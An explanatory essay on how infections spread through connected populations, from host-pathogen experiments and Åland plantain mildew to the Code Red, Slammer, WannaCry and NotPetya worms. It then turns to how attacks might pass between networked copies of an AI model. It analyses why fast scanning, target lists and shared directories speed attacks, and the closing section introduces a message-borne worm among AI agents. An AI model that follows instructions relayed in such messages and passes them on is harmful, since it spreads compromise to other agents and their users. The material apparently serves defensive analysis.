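Boots and Sasaki (1999), in *"Small Worlds" and the Evolution of Virulence*, modelled hosts living on the sites of a grid. Hosts reproduced only into neighbouring sites, but the researchers varied the share of infections that could jump to any site. As this share rose from zero, the virulence that the pathogen evolved increased slowly at first, then much faster beyond a certain level of connection. When every infection could jump, the pathogen evolved the same virulence as in a well-mixed population. They suggested that diseases may evolve to be more harmful as human populations become more connected.

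That prediction relies on the assumed trade-off between spreading and killing, which is hard to measure for most human diseases. Kerr, Neuhauser and colleagues observed the process in the laboratory in *Local Migration Promotes Competitive Restraint in a Host–Pathogen "Tragedy of the Commons"* (2006). They grew *E. coli* with T4, a virus that kills the bacteria it infects, in large arrays of small wells. A robot regularly moved a little liquid between wells, only between neighbours in some arrays and between any two wells in others.

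Two kinds of virus emerged, which the researchers called rapacious and prudent. In a well that contained both, the rapacious kind took most of the bacteria and displaced the prudent kind, but the prudent kind produced more viruses when it had a well to itself. Rapacious viruses evolved where liquid could move between any two wells, because they kept reaching wells with bacteria to exploit and prudent rivals to displace. Where liquid moved only between neighbouring wells, rapacious viruses tended to run out of both, and prudent ones dominated.

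The experiment also shows that too little movement can threaten survival, even for the virus, because nothing recolonises the wells where bacteria or viruses have died out. Too much movement makes the populations in all the wells rise and fall together, so they can all die out at once. A metapopulation persists best at an intermediate level of movement, where local extinctions happen at different times and migrants from nearby patches can recolonise.

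This restraint takes many generations of competition between variants. It would probably do little against a computer worm that spread unchanged through a network within minutes, because no milder variant would have time to emerge and outcompete it. If an attack on digital minds changed as it passed from copy to copy, the model suggests unrestricted contact would favour the more damaging versions, provided that faster spread also caused more damage. No experiment with AI agents has tested this.

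### Plantain and mildew in the Åland Islands

So far, isolated patches seem safer, since infections reach them less often and may become milder when they spread locally. The Åland Islands, between Finland and Sweden, provide an unusually large natural test of the first claim. Ribwort plantain, a common meadow plant, grows there in about 4,000 locations within an area of 50 by 70 km. *Spatially structured eco-evolutionary dynamics in a host-pathogen interaction render isolated populations vulnerable* (Höckerstedt, Numminen and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 field assistants have checked these locations every September since 2001 for powdery mildew, a fungus that covers the leaves with white spores and cannot live without the plant.

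The mildew survives as a metapopulation. It infects between 2% and 16% of the plantain populations in any year, and between 20% and 90% of its local populations die out each winter. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015) reports that the mildew lasts only one or two years at a time in most places and that its spores typically travel about a metre.

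The researchers measured each plantain population's connectivity by adding up all the other populations, giving more weight to large and nearby ones. With the mean dispersal distance they assumed, a population 2 km away counts 37% as much as one of the same size right beside it. In ecological theory, well-connected populations should have more disease, because spores can reach them from more places.

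*Ecological and evolutionary effects of fragmentation on infectious disease dynamics* (Jousimo, Tack and colleagues, 2014) reports 12 years of surveys in which the mildew colonised highly connected plant populations less often than expected and died out in them more often. In laboratory tests, plants from highly connected populations were more resistant to the fungus.

Höckerstedt and colleagues then used about 24,000 field observations from 2001 to 2008 to compare how much plant populations grew or shrank depending on whether they had mildew the year before. Infection reduced growth most in isolated populations. The estimates are fairly uncertain because infections were rare, but the model accounted for rainfall and drought, which also affect the plants.

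They also grew 190 plants from seed, ten from each of 19 populations, and brushed spores of four mildew strains onto their leaves. All 16 possible combinations of resistance and susceptibility to the four strains appeared. Well-connected populations had more of these combinations and higher average resistance. The fitted model implies that, among populations with no record of infection, a typical plant from a well-connected population had about a 62% chance of resisting the first strain, compared with about 10% for one from an isolated population.

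The proposed explanation is that resistance genes travel between populations. As Anna-Liisa Laine, who led the earlier study, says in *Habitat fragmentation increases vulnerability to disease in wild plants* (2014), a release from the Academy of Finland, "while plants stand still, their genes don't". Wind carries plantain pollen, so a well-connected population keeps receiving gene variants from its neighbours. Each variant may protect against only some mildew strains, so when a population has a mixture, many of its plants are likely to resist whichever strain arrives. An isolated population receives few new variants.

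The effect of past infections fits this explanation. Isolated populations that had already had mildew were more resistant than those that had not (about 28% against 10% for the first strain, in the same model), as one would expect if the disease had killed the most susceptible plants and left the others to reproduce. Well-connected populations were highly resistant even without any recorded infection, so their resistance had probably come from elsewhere.

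The evidence for gene movement is still indirect because the 2022 study used connectivity as a proxy for it. Isolated populations also grew more slowly than well-connected ones when neither had mildew, which suggests that inbreeding may have weakened them in other ways. The researchers' computer simulations reproduced the difference in resistance, but unlike the field surveys, they showed more disease on average in well-connected populations. The simulations matched the observed resistance pattern more often before the populations stabilized than in the long term, so the pattern on the islands might not be permanent.

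As with influenza and air travel, traffic may be a better measure of connection here than distance. *The spread of a wild plant pathogen is driven by the road network* found that 39% of the plantain populations lie directly beside a road.

Other diseases don't all follow this pattern. Van Dijk, Ehrlén and Tack (2022), in *The relationship between pathogen life‐history traits and metapopulation dynamics*, spent four years tracking four fungi that infect wood anemones in a Swedish forest. Two, both rust fungi that mainly survive in the plants' underground stems, were more common in well-connected patches, as simple theory predicts. The other two, which infect new plants mostly through spores, were at least as common in isolated patches. How a pathogen travels and where it spends the winter therefore seem to affect whether isolation protects its hosts.

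Connection can also help the pathogen improve. Penczykowski and colleagues report that plants in well-connected mildew populations more often carried several strains at once, and that populations with more of these mixed infections had worse epidemics. They also describe a more general prediction, supported by comparisons across many species, that whichever side moves between populations more easily should be ahead in the evolutionary contest. On Åland, pollen can probably spread resistance further than spores usually carry mildew. Similarly, Huffaker's prey mites survived because they could cross barriers that stopped the predators.

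Isolation therefore blocks defences as well as disease, and its overall effect depends on which would otherwise arrive first. *Disease, habitat fragmentation and conservation* (2002) modelled endangered animals that catch diseases from other species, and even in that model better-connected habitat helped the endangered species survive. For copies of a digital mind, the nearest equivalent of a resistance gene is a software fix. A barrier that kept an attack away from a group of copies could also keep out the fix, leaving them still vulnerable if the attack eventually got through.

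## How a network worm reaches its targets in minutes

Distance and gaps between populations don't slow a computer worm that picks addresses at random. Every machine on the internet has a numerical address, and the addressing system of the early 2000s allowed 2³² of them, or about 4.3 billion. An infected machine picks a number, sends the attack to that address, and repeats. Its location doesn't affect the choice, so a machine in Chicago is as likely to try an address in Seoul as one across the street, and the outbreak has no advancing front.

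The two best-documented worms of this kind are Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in 2001, and Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software in 2003. About 44% of the machines that Code Red infected were in the United States, 11% in South Korea, 5% in China and 4% in Taiwan. For Slammer the shares were 43%, 12%, 6% and 4%. The close match suggests that the distribution of infections depended on where vulnerable machines were, and hardly at all on where each worm started. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, called geographical boundaries "meaningless" in the face of such an attack.

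### How guessing sets the rate of spread

Suppose that each infected machine tries r addresses per second, and that N of the A possible addresses belong to vulnerable hosts that it can reach. Each guess then finds one with probability N/A, so the early infection rate per infected machine is

β = rN/A

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues use this formula with A = 2³². If 100,000 machines are vulnerable, about one guess in 43,000 succeeds. A worm making ten guesses a second finds a new victim roughly every 72 minutes, but at 1,000 guesses a second it finds one every 43 seconds.

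Because r and N are multiplied together, a worm can make up for having few targets by guessing faster. A larger address space slows the worm down. IPv6, the newer addressing system, has 2¹²⁸ addresses, so purely random guesses would almost never find a machine.

The formula assumes that a worm is equally likely to try any address, but some worms were designed to favour certain addresses. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that appeared in August 2001, chose only one address in eight at random. Otherwise it tried addresses similar to its own, which often belong to the same network. Moore and colleagues suggest that multiplying β by a constant is enough to model such worms, though Staniford and colleagues thought the uneven clustering of machines made these worms much harder to analyse.

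The formula also describes an average outbreak, and a real one can spread faster by chance. Moore and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks of a worm like Code Red. After four hours, the worm had infected 55% of the vulnerable hosts on average, but about 80% in the fastest few runs. Chance matters most at the start, when finding one vulnerable host sooner means that all the infections stemming from it also happen sooner.

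### Code Red

Code Red broke out on 19 July 2001. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown tracked it mainly by recording traffic to a research network that covered 1/256 of all internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact an address with no machine behind it, so most traffic to such addresses comes from worms and other scanners. Each infected machine tried about 11 addresses a second, so it would hit this network every 23 seconds on average.

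The worm appeared at about 10:00 UTC. The number of infected machines grew exponentially between 11:00 and 16:30, by which time the worm was infecting about 2,000 new machines a minute. At midnight its own code stopped it from spreading. By then the researchers had counted 359,104 infected addresses.

Later papers by some of the same researchers give Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes. In the logistic model's time-to-90% formula, ln(N − 1) + ln 9 is 15.0 for 359,000 hosts and one initial case. This corresponds to 21.6 doublings, or about 13 hours. A worm that started at 10:00 would reach 90% at about 23:20, shortly before the shutdown.

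This seems to match the record almost perfectly, except for the time of day. In the logistic model, new infections peak when half of the hosts are infected. With a 37-minute doubling time, that would happen at about 21:20, nearly five hours after the recorded peak.

The 37 minutes is probably the time in which cases multiply by e, or about 2.7, rather than the time in which they double. The logistic curve in *Code-Red* has a β of 1.6 per hour, which gives 37.5 minutes for 1/β and a doubling time, ln2/β, of 26 minutes. The peak rate of new infections also supports this reading. The model's maximum rate is βN/4, which is about 2,400 a minute with a β of 1.6 per hour, but only about 1,700 with a 37-minute doubling time.

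Staniford and colleagues found a β of 1.8 per hour from different data. With that value, the formula predicts 90% after 8.3 hours, or at about 18:20 UTC. Their fitted curve reaches 90% at about 18:10. Extended backwards, the curve gives a single infected machine at about 09:50, close to when the worm appeared. The curve from *Code-Red* fits the start less well, because it would require either an earlier release or about two dozen infected machines at 10:00.

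Code Red thus probably took about eight hours to infect most of its targets. Staniford and colleagues observed that the number of active copies stopped growing a few hours before midnight, which agrees with this estimate. The simple model fits the final stage less well. Zou, Gong and Towsley, in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, attribute the slowdown partly to countermeasures by users and internet providers, and partly to congestion the worm caused at some routers.

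With 11 guesses a second and 359,000 vulnerable hosts, the formula gives a β of about 3.3 per hour, roughly twice the values from the fitted curves. Some of the machines were probably switched off at any given time, and the average infected machine may have guessed more slowly than 11 times a second. A β calculated from scan rates is therefore reliable only to within a factor of two or so.

### Slammer

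The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many machines still lacked it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, reports that each infected machine at first found about seven new victims a minute, and that the number infected doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second.

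These two figures contain the same apparent slip as the Code Red figure. At seven victims a minute, 1/β is 8.6 seconds, but cases double every 6 seconds. Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004), in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, in fact call 8.5 seconds the worm's "time constant". The difference matters little for the prediction. Infecting 90% of 75,000 vulnerable hosts takes 19.4 doublings, which last 2 minutes 45 seconds at 8.5 seconds each and just under 2 minutes at 6 seconds each.

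*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within 10 minutes. Ten minutes is an upper limit, because the researchers' monitors couldn't tell exactly when each machine was infected, but after the first few minutes Slammer clearly spread more slowly than the logistic curve predicts.

The worm's growth slowed mainly because it filled the network with its own traffic. Exponential growth requires each newly infected machine to add to the total number of guesses at addresses. Once the infected machines at a site had used up its internet connection, another infected machine there could only take capacity from the others. The worldwide total levelled off after about three minutes at just over 55 million guesses a second. At the early average of 4,000 guesses a second per machine, about 14,000 machines could have produced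 that total, and all 75,000 infected machines would have produced 300 million.

When the total rate of guesses is fixed, an outbreak slows down differently than in the logistic model. At 55 million guesses a second, each address receives one about every 78 seconds. The share of vulnerable hosts still uninfected then falls as e^(−t/78), with t in seconds, so it drops to a tenth of its starting value in about three minutes. The total rate took three minutes to level off, so the worm reached 90% of vulnerable hosts in at most about six minutes.

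That is still faster than the researchers' estimate that the worm, at its peak rate, would need a little over 10 minutes to scan 90% of the internet. Uneven congestion probably accounts for some of the difference. Some networks shut down under the load, and vulnerable machines behind a full connection would have received fewer of the worm's packets.

Slammer's random-number generator was flawed and confined each infected machine to a fixed subset of internet addresses, so many machines could never reach certain networks. Unlike copies of the first version of Code Red, Slammer's machines started from different points and covered different subsets, so together they could still reach the whole internet. In their first announcement, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) wrote that the bugs limited their estimate of the total infected but "did not slow the spread".

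Slammer carried no code meant to do damage, but its traffic alone disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call centre's data-entry terminals. Within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's packets, which reduced the congestion but did nothing to limit the number of victims, because the worm had already infected almost all of them. By the logistic formula, an alarm set off when 1% of the vulnerable hosts were infected would have come only about a minute before 90% were. Congestion stretched that to several minutes, which still gave people far too little time to respond.

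### Why a single packet was so much faster

Both worms guessed at random, and Slammer had fewer targets. It spread faster because it guessed several hundred times as often.

Code Red had to open a connection to an address before it could send its code, which was about 4 kilobytes. Most addresses never replied, and the worm had to wait for each of those attempts to time out. An infected machine made about 100 attempts in parallel but completed only 11 a second in total, so each attempt must have taken roughly nine seconds. Most of that time was spent waiting, so a faster internet connection would have helped little.

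Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send packets as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting to find out whether anyone had received them. A machine with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could in principle send more than 30,000 packets a second. The highest rate that the researchers observed was 26,000, and the early average was about 4,000.

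| | Code Red (July 2001) | Slammer (January 2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Infected addresses counted | 359,104 | 74,856 |
| Guesses needed per vulnerable host, from these counts | 12,000 | 57,000 |
| Guesses per second per infected machine | about 11 | about 4,000 |
| Early infections per infected machine | 1.6–1.8 per hour | about 7 per minute |
| Doubling time from that rate | 23–26 minutes | about 6 seconds |
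| Predicted time to 90% | 8–9 hours | about 2 minutes |
| Recorded time to 90% | about 8 hours (from fitted curves) | less than 10 minutes |

Slammer made about 360 times as many guesses per machine as Code Red and had about a fifth as many targets, so β = rN/A predicts that it would spread about 76 times as fast. Its measured early rate was about 250 times Code Red's. Code Red was slower than the formula predicts, and Slammer probably had more targets than anyone counted.

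Fast guessing also weakens the protection that uncommon software has against random attacks. If only 20,000 machines are vulnerable, a worm making 11 guesses a second, as Code Red did, needs about 66 hours to reach 90% of them. At Slammer's rate of 4,000 guesses a second, it needs about 11 minutes, if the network can carry the traffic. Researchers who studied Slammer more cautiously estimated under an hour, and warned that less popular programs had become practical targets.

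### What the 90% figure counts

The estimate that Slammer infected 90% of vulnerable hosts covers only machines with the database software that were switched on, lacked the fix and could receive the worm's packets from the internet. A database behind a firewall, which blocks unwanted traffic, might have had the same flaw without belonging to this group. Nobody had a list of all machines with the software, so the researchers used the worm's scanning to estimate how much of the internet it had covered.

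Even the number of infected machines is only a lower limit. The monitors recorded 74,856 addresses in the first 30 minutes, but they missed any infected machine whose subset of addresses did not include the monitored networks. The formula for β gives a rough estimate of about 125,000 vulnerable hosts, if each infected machine made 4,000 guesses a second and found seven victims a minute. This estimate is no more reliable than the similar one for Code Red, which was off by a factor of two, but it fits the researchers' view that the real number could be considerably higher than 75,000.

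Counting addresses can also overstate the number of infected machines, because many internet providers give a machine a new address each time it connects. Between 2 and 16 August 2001, Moore, Shannon and Brown saw two million addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period. They concluded that addresses are a poor measure of an outbreak over periods longer than a day. The July count covered less than a day, so this problem should have affected it much less. However, that count could have missed machines, since a whole office may share one public address and be counted as one infected host.

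These uncertainties affect the estimated size of the two outbreaks much more than their estimated speed. At a fixed β, twice as many hosts would have added only about 26 minutes to Code Red's spread and a few seconds to Slammer's. The researchers could calculate the growth rates from how quickly scanning traffic increased, without knowing how many machines were vulnerable.

### If every address were known in advance

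Nearly all of a random-scanning worm's guesses miss. By the recorded count, Slammer needed about 57,000 guesses to find each vulnerable machine, and finding a new one took even more once some were already infected. A worm that started with a list of vulnerable machines' addresses could skip the search. In 2002, Staniford and colleagues called this hypothetical program a flash worm and estimated that it could infect a million hosts in less than 30 seconds.

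Michal Zalewski objected to the 30-second figure in a 2001 message, which Staniford (2001) quotes in *Re: Flash Worms*. He guessed that network outages and overloaded links would make the attack take much longer, and that firewalls and differences between systems would limit how many machines it could reach.

The 2004 paper concluded that the earlier estimate was far too slow. In its simulation, a single-packet worm like Slammer infected 95% of one million vulnerable hosts in 510 milliseconds, and 99% in 1.2 seconds. The last few took longest because some parts of the internet had poor connections. A worm that had to wait for a reply before sending its contents, as Code Red did, would still reach 95% in about 1.3 seconds.

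The logistic formula doesn't work at these speeds because it ignores the time packets take to cross the internet. If every attempt hit a vulnerable host, β would equal the number of attempts per second. At Slammer's rate of 4,000 attempts per second, the formula gives 4 milliseconds as the time to infect 90% of a million hosts. But no outbreak could have spread that fast, because a packet took 103 milliseconds on average to cross the internet, according to measurements that Staniford and colleagues used. The simulation included this delay, and its result of half a second is only about five average crossings.

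Congestion probably would not have protected the victims. It slowed Slammer only because Slammer made an enormous number of failed guesses, which a more accurate attack would largely avoid. The simulated worm wasted so few packets that it needed only about 10 gigabits per second of network capacity at its peak, compared with about 165 for Slammer, even though it could infect more than ten times as many machines.

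The half-second result depends on generous assumptions. The attacker has a complete and correct list of targets before the attack begins, the first machine has a connection of 750 megabits per second, and the machines that pass the worm on are among the fastest 5% of those infected in an earlier outbreak. *Top speed of flash worms revisited* (Nicol, 2006) also stresses how much the result relies on machines with high bandwidth. Half a second is not a strict minimum, however, because Nicol made the simulated worm almost twice as fast under the same bandwidth and delay assumptions by changing the order in which these machines sent their packets.

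A perfect list is probably the least realistic assumption. Machines change addresses, get fixed or go offline, so any real list would be partly out of date. The attack would miss vulnerable machines that weren't on the list. It could also miss some that were, because a listed machine that was no longer vulnerable would not pass the worm on to the targets assigned to it. Nobody had reported a flash worm in the wild by 2004. The simulation therefore shows how fast the internet of that time could have carried an attack that didn't need to search for targets, but not how often an attacker could meet those conditions or how many machines would be open to infection.

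Ordinary contact lists can supply the target addresses a flash worm needs. If a worm spreads through users' instant-messaging contacts, the attacker doesn't have to compile a list, because each victim already has the addresses of others. Staniford and colleagues cite rough calculations by Neal Hindocha and Eric Chien that such a worm would infect 500,000 machines in between 6 and 157 seconds, depending on the assumptions.

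Networked copies of a digital mind might keep a shared directory so that they could work together, and an attack that had taken over one copy could use it to find the rest without guessing. The directory would probably be more accurate than an attacker's list, because the copies would need to keep it up to date for their own use. The attack could then avoid almost all of the searching that took up most of Code Red's eight hours. It would still have to work on each copy, and if it spread through messages, it could go no faster than the copies read and answered them.

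## Why worms did not reach every vulnerable machine

The 90% figure for Slammer excludes machines that had the same flaw but could not receive its packets. Because of such gaps, computer networks have a population structure that depends on which machines can send traffic to which others, and hardly at all on distance.

Firewalls and private addresses create much of this structure. Private addresses work only inside one network, so an office's machines usually share a single public address for outside contact. An unexpected packet sent to that address normally goes no further, so a worm that guesses public addresses will miss the vulnerable machines inside the office. Once the worm has infected one of them, it can often reach the rest, because organisations leave internal traffic open so that staff can share files. An organisation's network therefore resembles a patch in a metapopulation,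 with many contacts inside and few across its boundary.

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment, broke out on 12 May 2017. It exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Lee, Mercer and colleagues at the security group Talos found that each infected machine tried to infect addresses on its own local network and random addresses across the internet.

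The worm's guesses at addresses were far more likely to succeed on a local network than across the internet. Rapid7, a security company, scanned the internet and found more than 800,000 Windows machines that exposed the file-sharing service to anyone. Other researchers estimated that up to 30% of them were vulnerable, though Rapid7 thought the share could be higher. At 30%, the worm could reach about 240,000 vulnerable machines directly, or one for every 18,000 possible addresses. On an office network with 50 vulnerable machines among 254 addresses, about one guess in five would find a target.

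### The hours before the kill switch

On each new machine, WannaCry first tried to contact a particular web domain, so requests for the domain left a rough record of the outbreak. The worm would have stopped if a server had answered, but nobody had registered the domain, so the worm went on to encrypt files and attack other machines.

Kaspersky Lab found signs in network logs that the worm may have started to spread on 11 May, but the main outbreak began the next morning. Lee and colleagues report the first requests for the domain at 07:24 UTC and a rise in scanning of their decoy machines shortly before 09:00. According to WEIS Radio's *A timeline of the WannaCry cyberattack*, the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica was among the first large organisations to report an attack, and English hospitals were reporting problems by late morning.

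*Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018) records how reports of attacks increased in England's National Health Service (NHS). Just after 12:00 UTC, officials knew of attacks at four trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. By 15:00 they knew of 16. The number of reports thus doubled about every 90 minutes, although this partly measures how quickly staff noticed and reported the problem.

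Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, returned from lunch at about 13:30 UTC and obtained a sample of the worm. He recounts in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, written under the name MalwareTech (2017), that he saw the worm contact an unregistered domain and promptly registered it. The article *WannaCry ransomware attack* puts the registration at 15:03 UTC. From then on, the worm shut itself down on any newly infected machine that could contact the domain.

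Hutchins did not yet know he had stopped it. He had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year, mainly to track infected machines. At about 17:23 UTC he asked a colleague to examine the code, and they briefly feared that the registration had caused the encryption. According to official NHS accounts, a researcher activated the "kill switch" in the evening, which is probably when its effect became known.

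At the time of the registration, the outbreak had run for 7 hours and 39 minutes, counting from the first recorded request. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry*, an analysis by Hutchins's employer, estimates that the worm had encrypted files on a few hundred thousand machines by then. If it started on one machine and reached 200,000, the number infected doubled about every 26 minutes on average, which is close to Code Red's rate. If the attackers started it on many machines at once, doubling took longer.

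Machines that were already infected when the domain was registered could go on attacking others for up to 24 hours, and the requests that Lee and colleagues recorded peaked about two hours after the registration. But most new victims no longer became attackers, so the worm could not keep spreading exponentially.

The kill switch also failed to protect some networks because a barrier kept the remedy out, as happened with the isolated plantains on Åland. Recorded Future's *What Is WannaCry?* cites a researcher who found that the worm could not use a proxy, a server through which many companies route their web traffic. On those networks the worm got no answer from the domain and kept running. Kryptos Logic adds that some internet providers and firewall operators may have blocked the domain by mistake.

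Attackers soon tried to overload the servers behind the domain, which could have switched the worm back on. Other people released altered versions. In *WannaCry new variants detected* (2017), msuiche describes registering a second domain on 14 May, which stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading a new version. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports another registration the next day. Kaspersky Lab thought a version with no domain check was not spreading, possibly because of a bug, but Recorded Future had heard from researchers that it spread throughout the weekend.

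### Why the totals differ

Smart quotes an estimate by Europol, the European police agency, of more than 230,000 infected computers in at least 150 countries within a day. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, gives more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The country counts may differ because of timing, since Healthcare IT News' *Wannacry timeline* gives about 100 countries after 24 hours and 150 by 15 May.

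The best-known estimate of WannaCry's victims, 200,000, probably came from the sinkhole, the server that received all traffic to the registered domain. Kryptos Logic, which ran the sinkhole, presumes so. The sinkhole could record contacts only after the domain was registered, when its replies were already stopping the worm. The estimate therefore probably includes many machines whose files WannaCry never encrypted.

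In an interview published by TechCentral, Hutchins recalled that the number of systems contacting the domain rose to 200,000 within an hour. Kryptos Logic counted about 100,000 internet addresses in two days, which is hard to reconcile with his figure unless he was remembering contacts rather than systems, or many machines shared an address. A Kaspersky Lab statement in Information Security Buzz describes the 200,000 as "hits", meaning contacts. *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (MalwareTech, 2017) gives a later count that excludes web browsers, because thousands of curious people had clicked on links to the domain.

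| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | Kaspersky users attacked, by 15 May | Information Security Buzz |
| about 100,000 | addresses contacting the sinkhole in the most active two days | Kryptos Logic |
| about 200,000 | contacts with the sinkhole by 15 May | Information Security Buzz |
| 416,989 | contacts not made by web browsers, by 19 May | MalwareTech |
| about 727,000 | addresses of likely victims over about two weeks | Kryptos Logic |
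| 2–3 million | estimated machines that the worm entered but did not disrupt, over about two weeks | Kryptos Logic |

Counts of addresses can be too low or too high, as they were for Code Red. The number of contacts rises each time an infected machine restarts or another machine attacks it again. The sinkhole also missed machines behind proxies. The 2–3 million estimate is meant to correct for these problems, but it depends on assumptions such as one to three restarts a day.

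### Did WannaCry reach most vulnerable hosts within hours?

WannaCry spread quickly, but its speed doesn't show what share of vulnerable hosts it reached. Kaspersky's *The chronicle of WannaCry* reports tens of thousands of infected systems per hour, and 200,000 machines in under eight hours would average about 26,000 an hour. The outbreak ended early, however, and none of the measurements above suggests that the worm reached most vulnerable hosts, while several suggest that it did not.

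Rapid7 reports that other researchers' scans found infection rates of around 2% among the exposed machines. If the estimate that 30% were vulnerable refers to the same machines, the worm had infected only about one in 15 of the vulnerable hosts it could reach directly. The true share may have been higher, because some owners had probably disconnected or repaired infected machines before the scans, but it would have to be more than seven times higher for the worm to have infected most of those hosts.

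Similarly, if Kryptos Logic's estimates are right, the worm hit 300,000 machines before the registration and entered another 2–3 million in the following two weeks, so the first group was only about a tenth of the total. According to Health Data Management's *WannaCry infected more systems globally than initially reported*, the company later told US lawmakers that the kill switch may have spared 10–15 million systems in just over a month. These are rough estimates from a company that sells security services, but the early victims would still be a minority even if the estimates were far off.

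In England, WannaCry infected 34 of 236 trusts (14%) and 595 of 7,454 general practices (8%). The National Audit Office reports that only 44% of practices had applied the necessary fixes by the evening of 14 May, after two days of emergency work, so far more practices lacked the fixes than were infected. The worm presumably could not reach some of the unpatched practices that escaped infection, and others may have been lucky. Twenty-nine of the infected trusts were in two NHS regions. NHS England attributes this to the worm arriving there earlier in the day, before the kill switch was activated.

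Vulnerable machines can stay out of a worm's reach for days. One organisation that Kryptos Logic monitored had no infections in the first 72 hours and a single one on 18 May. A week later its network had contacted the sinkhole almost 150,000 times, and Kryptos Logic guessed from this that the worm had entered at least 15,000 machines. These machines had presumably been vulnerable all along, but no infected machine had been able to contact them.

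WannaCry was still causing sudden outbreaks in new networks seven months after it first spread, according to Kryptos Logic's December 2017 review, *WannaCry*. The review links some of the increased activity to changes in firewalls or other infrastructure. One example is a July surge, apparently from an American cloud provider, that produced 6 million contacts in two days. A vulnerable host can therefore become reachable at any time, even if neither the host nor the worm has changed.

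### Fast inside a network, slower between networks

Nguyen, Alain and colleagues, in *How Fast Does Malware Leveraging EternalBlue Propagate?*, measured how fast a worm spreads once it is inside a network. They connected 50 vulnerable Windows 7 virtual machines to a single switch with no barriers between them, infected one, and recorded when each of the others was infected. They did this ten times with WannaCry and ten times with NotPetya, a destructive program that used the same Windows flaw and struck in June 2017.

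WannaCry took an average of 836 seconds, or about 14 minutes, to infect all 50 machines. It infected the second machine after one to four minutes, and each newly infected machine then began attacking the others. At its fastest, the worm infected 16 machines in 100 seconds. Growth wasn't exponential, perhaps because 50 machines were too few for exponential growth to appear.

NotPetya took 1,454 seconds, or about 24 minutes, to infect all the machines. It spent more than 1,200 of those seconds searching and waiting before it infected a second machine, then infected another about every five seconds. The first machine infected all the others before any of them could begin to attack, so the number of victims rose at a steady rate.

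WannaCry took about 1,614 seconds when it had to search a range of addresses 256 times as large. That was only about twice as long as with the smaller range, because it tried the addresses in a regular order and reached the occupied ones fairly early. NotPetya also slowed down. Empty addresses can therefore delay a worm even on an open network, though much less than their number might suggest.

These times probably don't describe a typical company. Every machine in the experiment was vulnerable, which would make the worm spread faster than on a network where many machines had the fix. But NotPetya also tries to log in to other machines with login details stolen from its victims, and this failed in the experiment. On a real network where one administrator's login worked on many machines, NotPetya could presumably have spread faster and infected machines that had the fix.

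How quickly NotPetya moved from one organisation to another is much less clear. In the experiment it searched only the local range of addresses, whereas WannaCry also tries random addresses across the internet, so NotPetya had fewer ways to reach an unconnected company. Kryptos Logic reports that at FedEx the damage stayed within TNT, a subsidiary that operated in Ukraine, where the attack had first struck. This suggests that boundaries held even inside one corporate group. FedEx lost at least $300 million and the shipping company Maersk lost $200–300 million, which shows how severe the damage could be within an organisation but does not measure speed. The claim that NotPetya moved more slowly between organisations is therefore an inference from the program's design and a few cases.

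### Which brakes would copies have?

Some of the limits on how far these worms spread were accidental. Organisations adopted private addresses largely because public ones were scarce, and this happened to protect them against worms. Slammer generated so much traffic that it slowed its own spread. In Kryptos Logic's tests, WannaCry's attack crashed Windows XP machines or did nothing to them, but never infected them. WannaCry's kill switch was probably a mistake. Hutchins believes its developers meant the domain check to detect the artificial environments in which researchers study malware, since these often answer every request.

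Copies of a digital mind on a shared network would probably have few of these accidental protections. Private addresses would not hide them from each other if they kept a shared directory. If they ran the same software, an attack that worked on one copy would be unlikely to merely crash the next. A paused copy would be out of reach, like an office computer switched off for the weekend, but it would still be vulnerable when it resumed.

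Deliberate defences such as firewalls and separate networks could protect copies as well as they protect office computers, if someone built and maintained them. The National Audit Office concluded that properly managed firewalls would have protected NHS organisations from WannaCry even without the fix. Smart makes the same point about firewalls facing N3, the private network that connected NHS sites across England and helped the worm to spread. A firewall around the outside of a shared network does little to stop an infection that is already inside.

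A firewall also has to let useful traffic through. WannaCry spread through file sharing, which organisations had left open internally because people needed it. Copies that worked together would need to exchange messages, and a firewall that allowed those messages could also let through an attack they carried.

Software fixes would help copies too, but only if the fixes reached the template as well as the copies already running. Kryptos Logic's December review lists old Windows images, the stored files from which new machines start, among the reasons WannaCry persisted. Machines started from these images lacked the fix, and the worm could infect them before they updated. Copies started from an old template could bring back a flaw in the same way.

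Emergency intervention depends on people acting in time. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that someone was bound to register the kill switch domain, because researchers routinely do this. The luck was mainly that registering it stopped the worm. Hospitals also tried to protect themselves by shutting down systems or disconnecting from N3, and 46 trusts reported disruption without reporting an infection.

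An operator who controlled all the copies might be able to pause them at once, which nobody could do with the world's Windows machines. The operator would still have to notice the attack first. Hutchins registered the domain more than seven hours after the outbreak began, when WannaCry still had many machines left to infect, but a response that slow would have been far too late against a worm as fast as Slammer.

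## How attacks pass between copies of an AI model

The Slammer worm infected a vulnerable machine as soon as its packet arrived. An attack that travels as a message between AI agents takes longer, because the recipient has to read the message, follow its instructions and then send the attack to another agent. Each step takes computing time and can fail.

### One transmission, step by step

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind and tested it on a closed network. Their agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal AI agents with more than 40,000 active installations.

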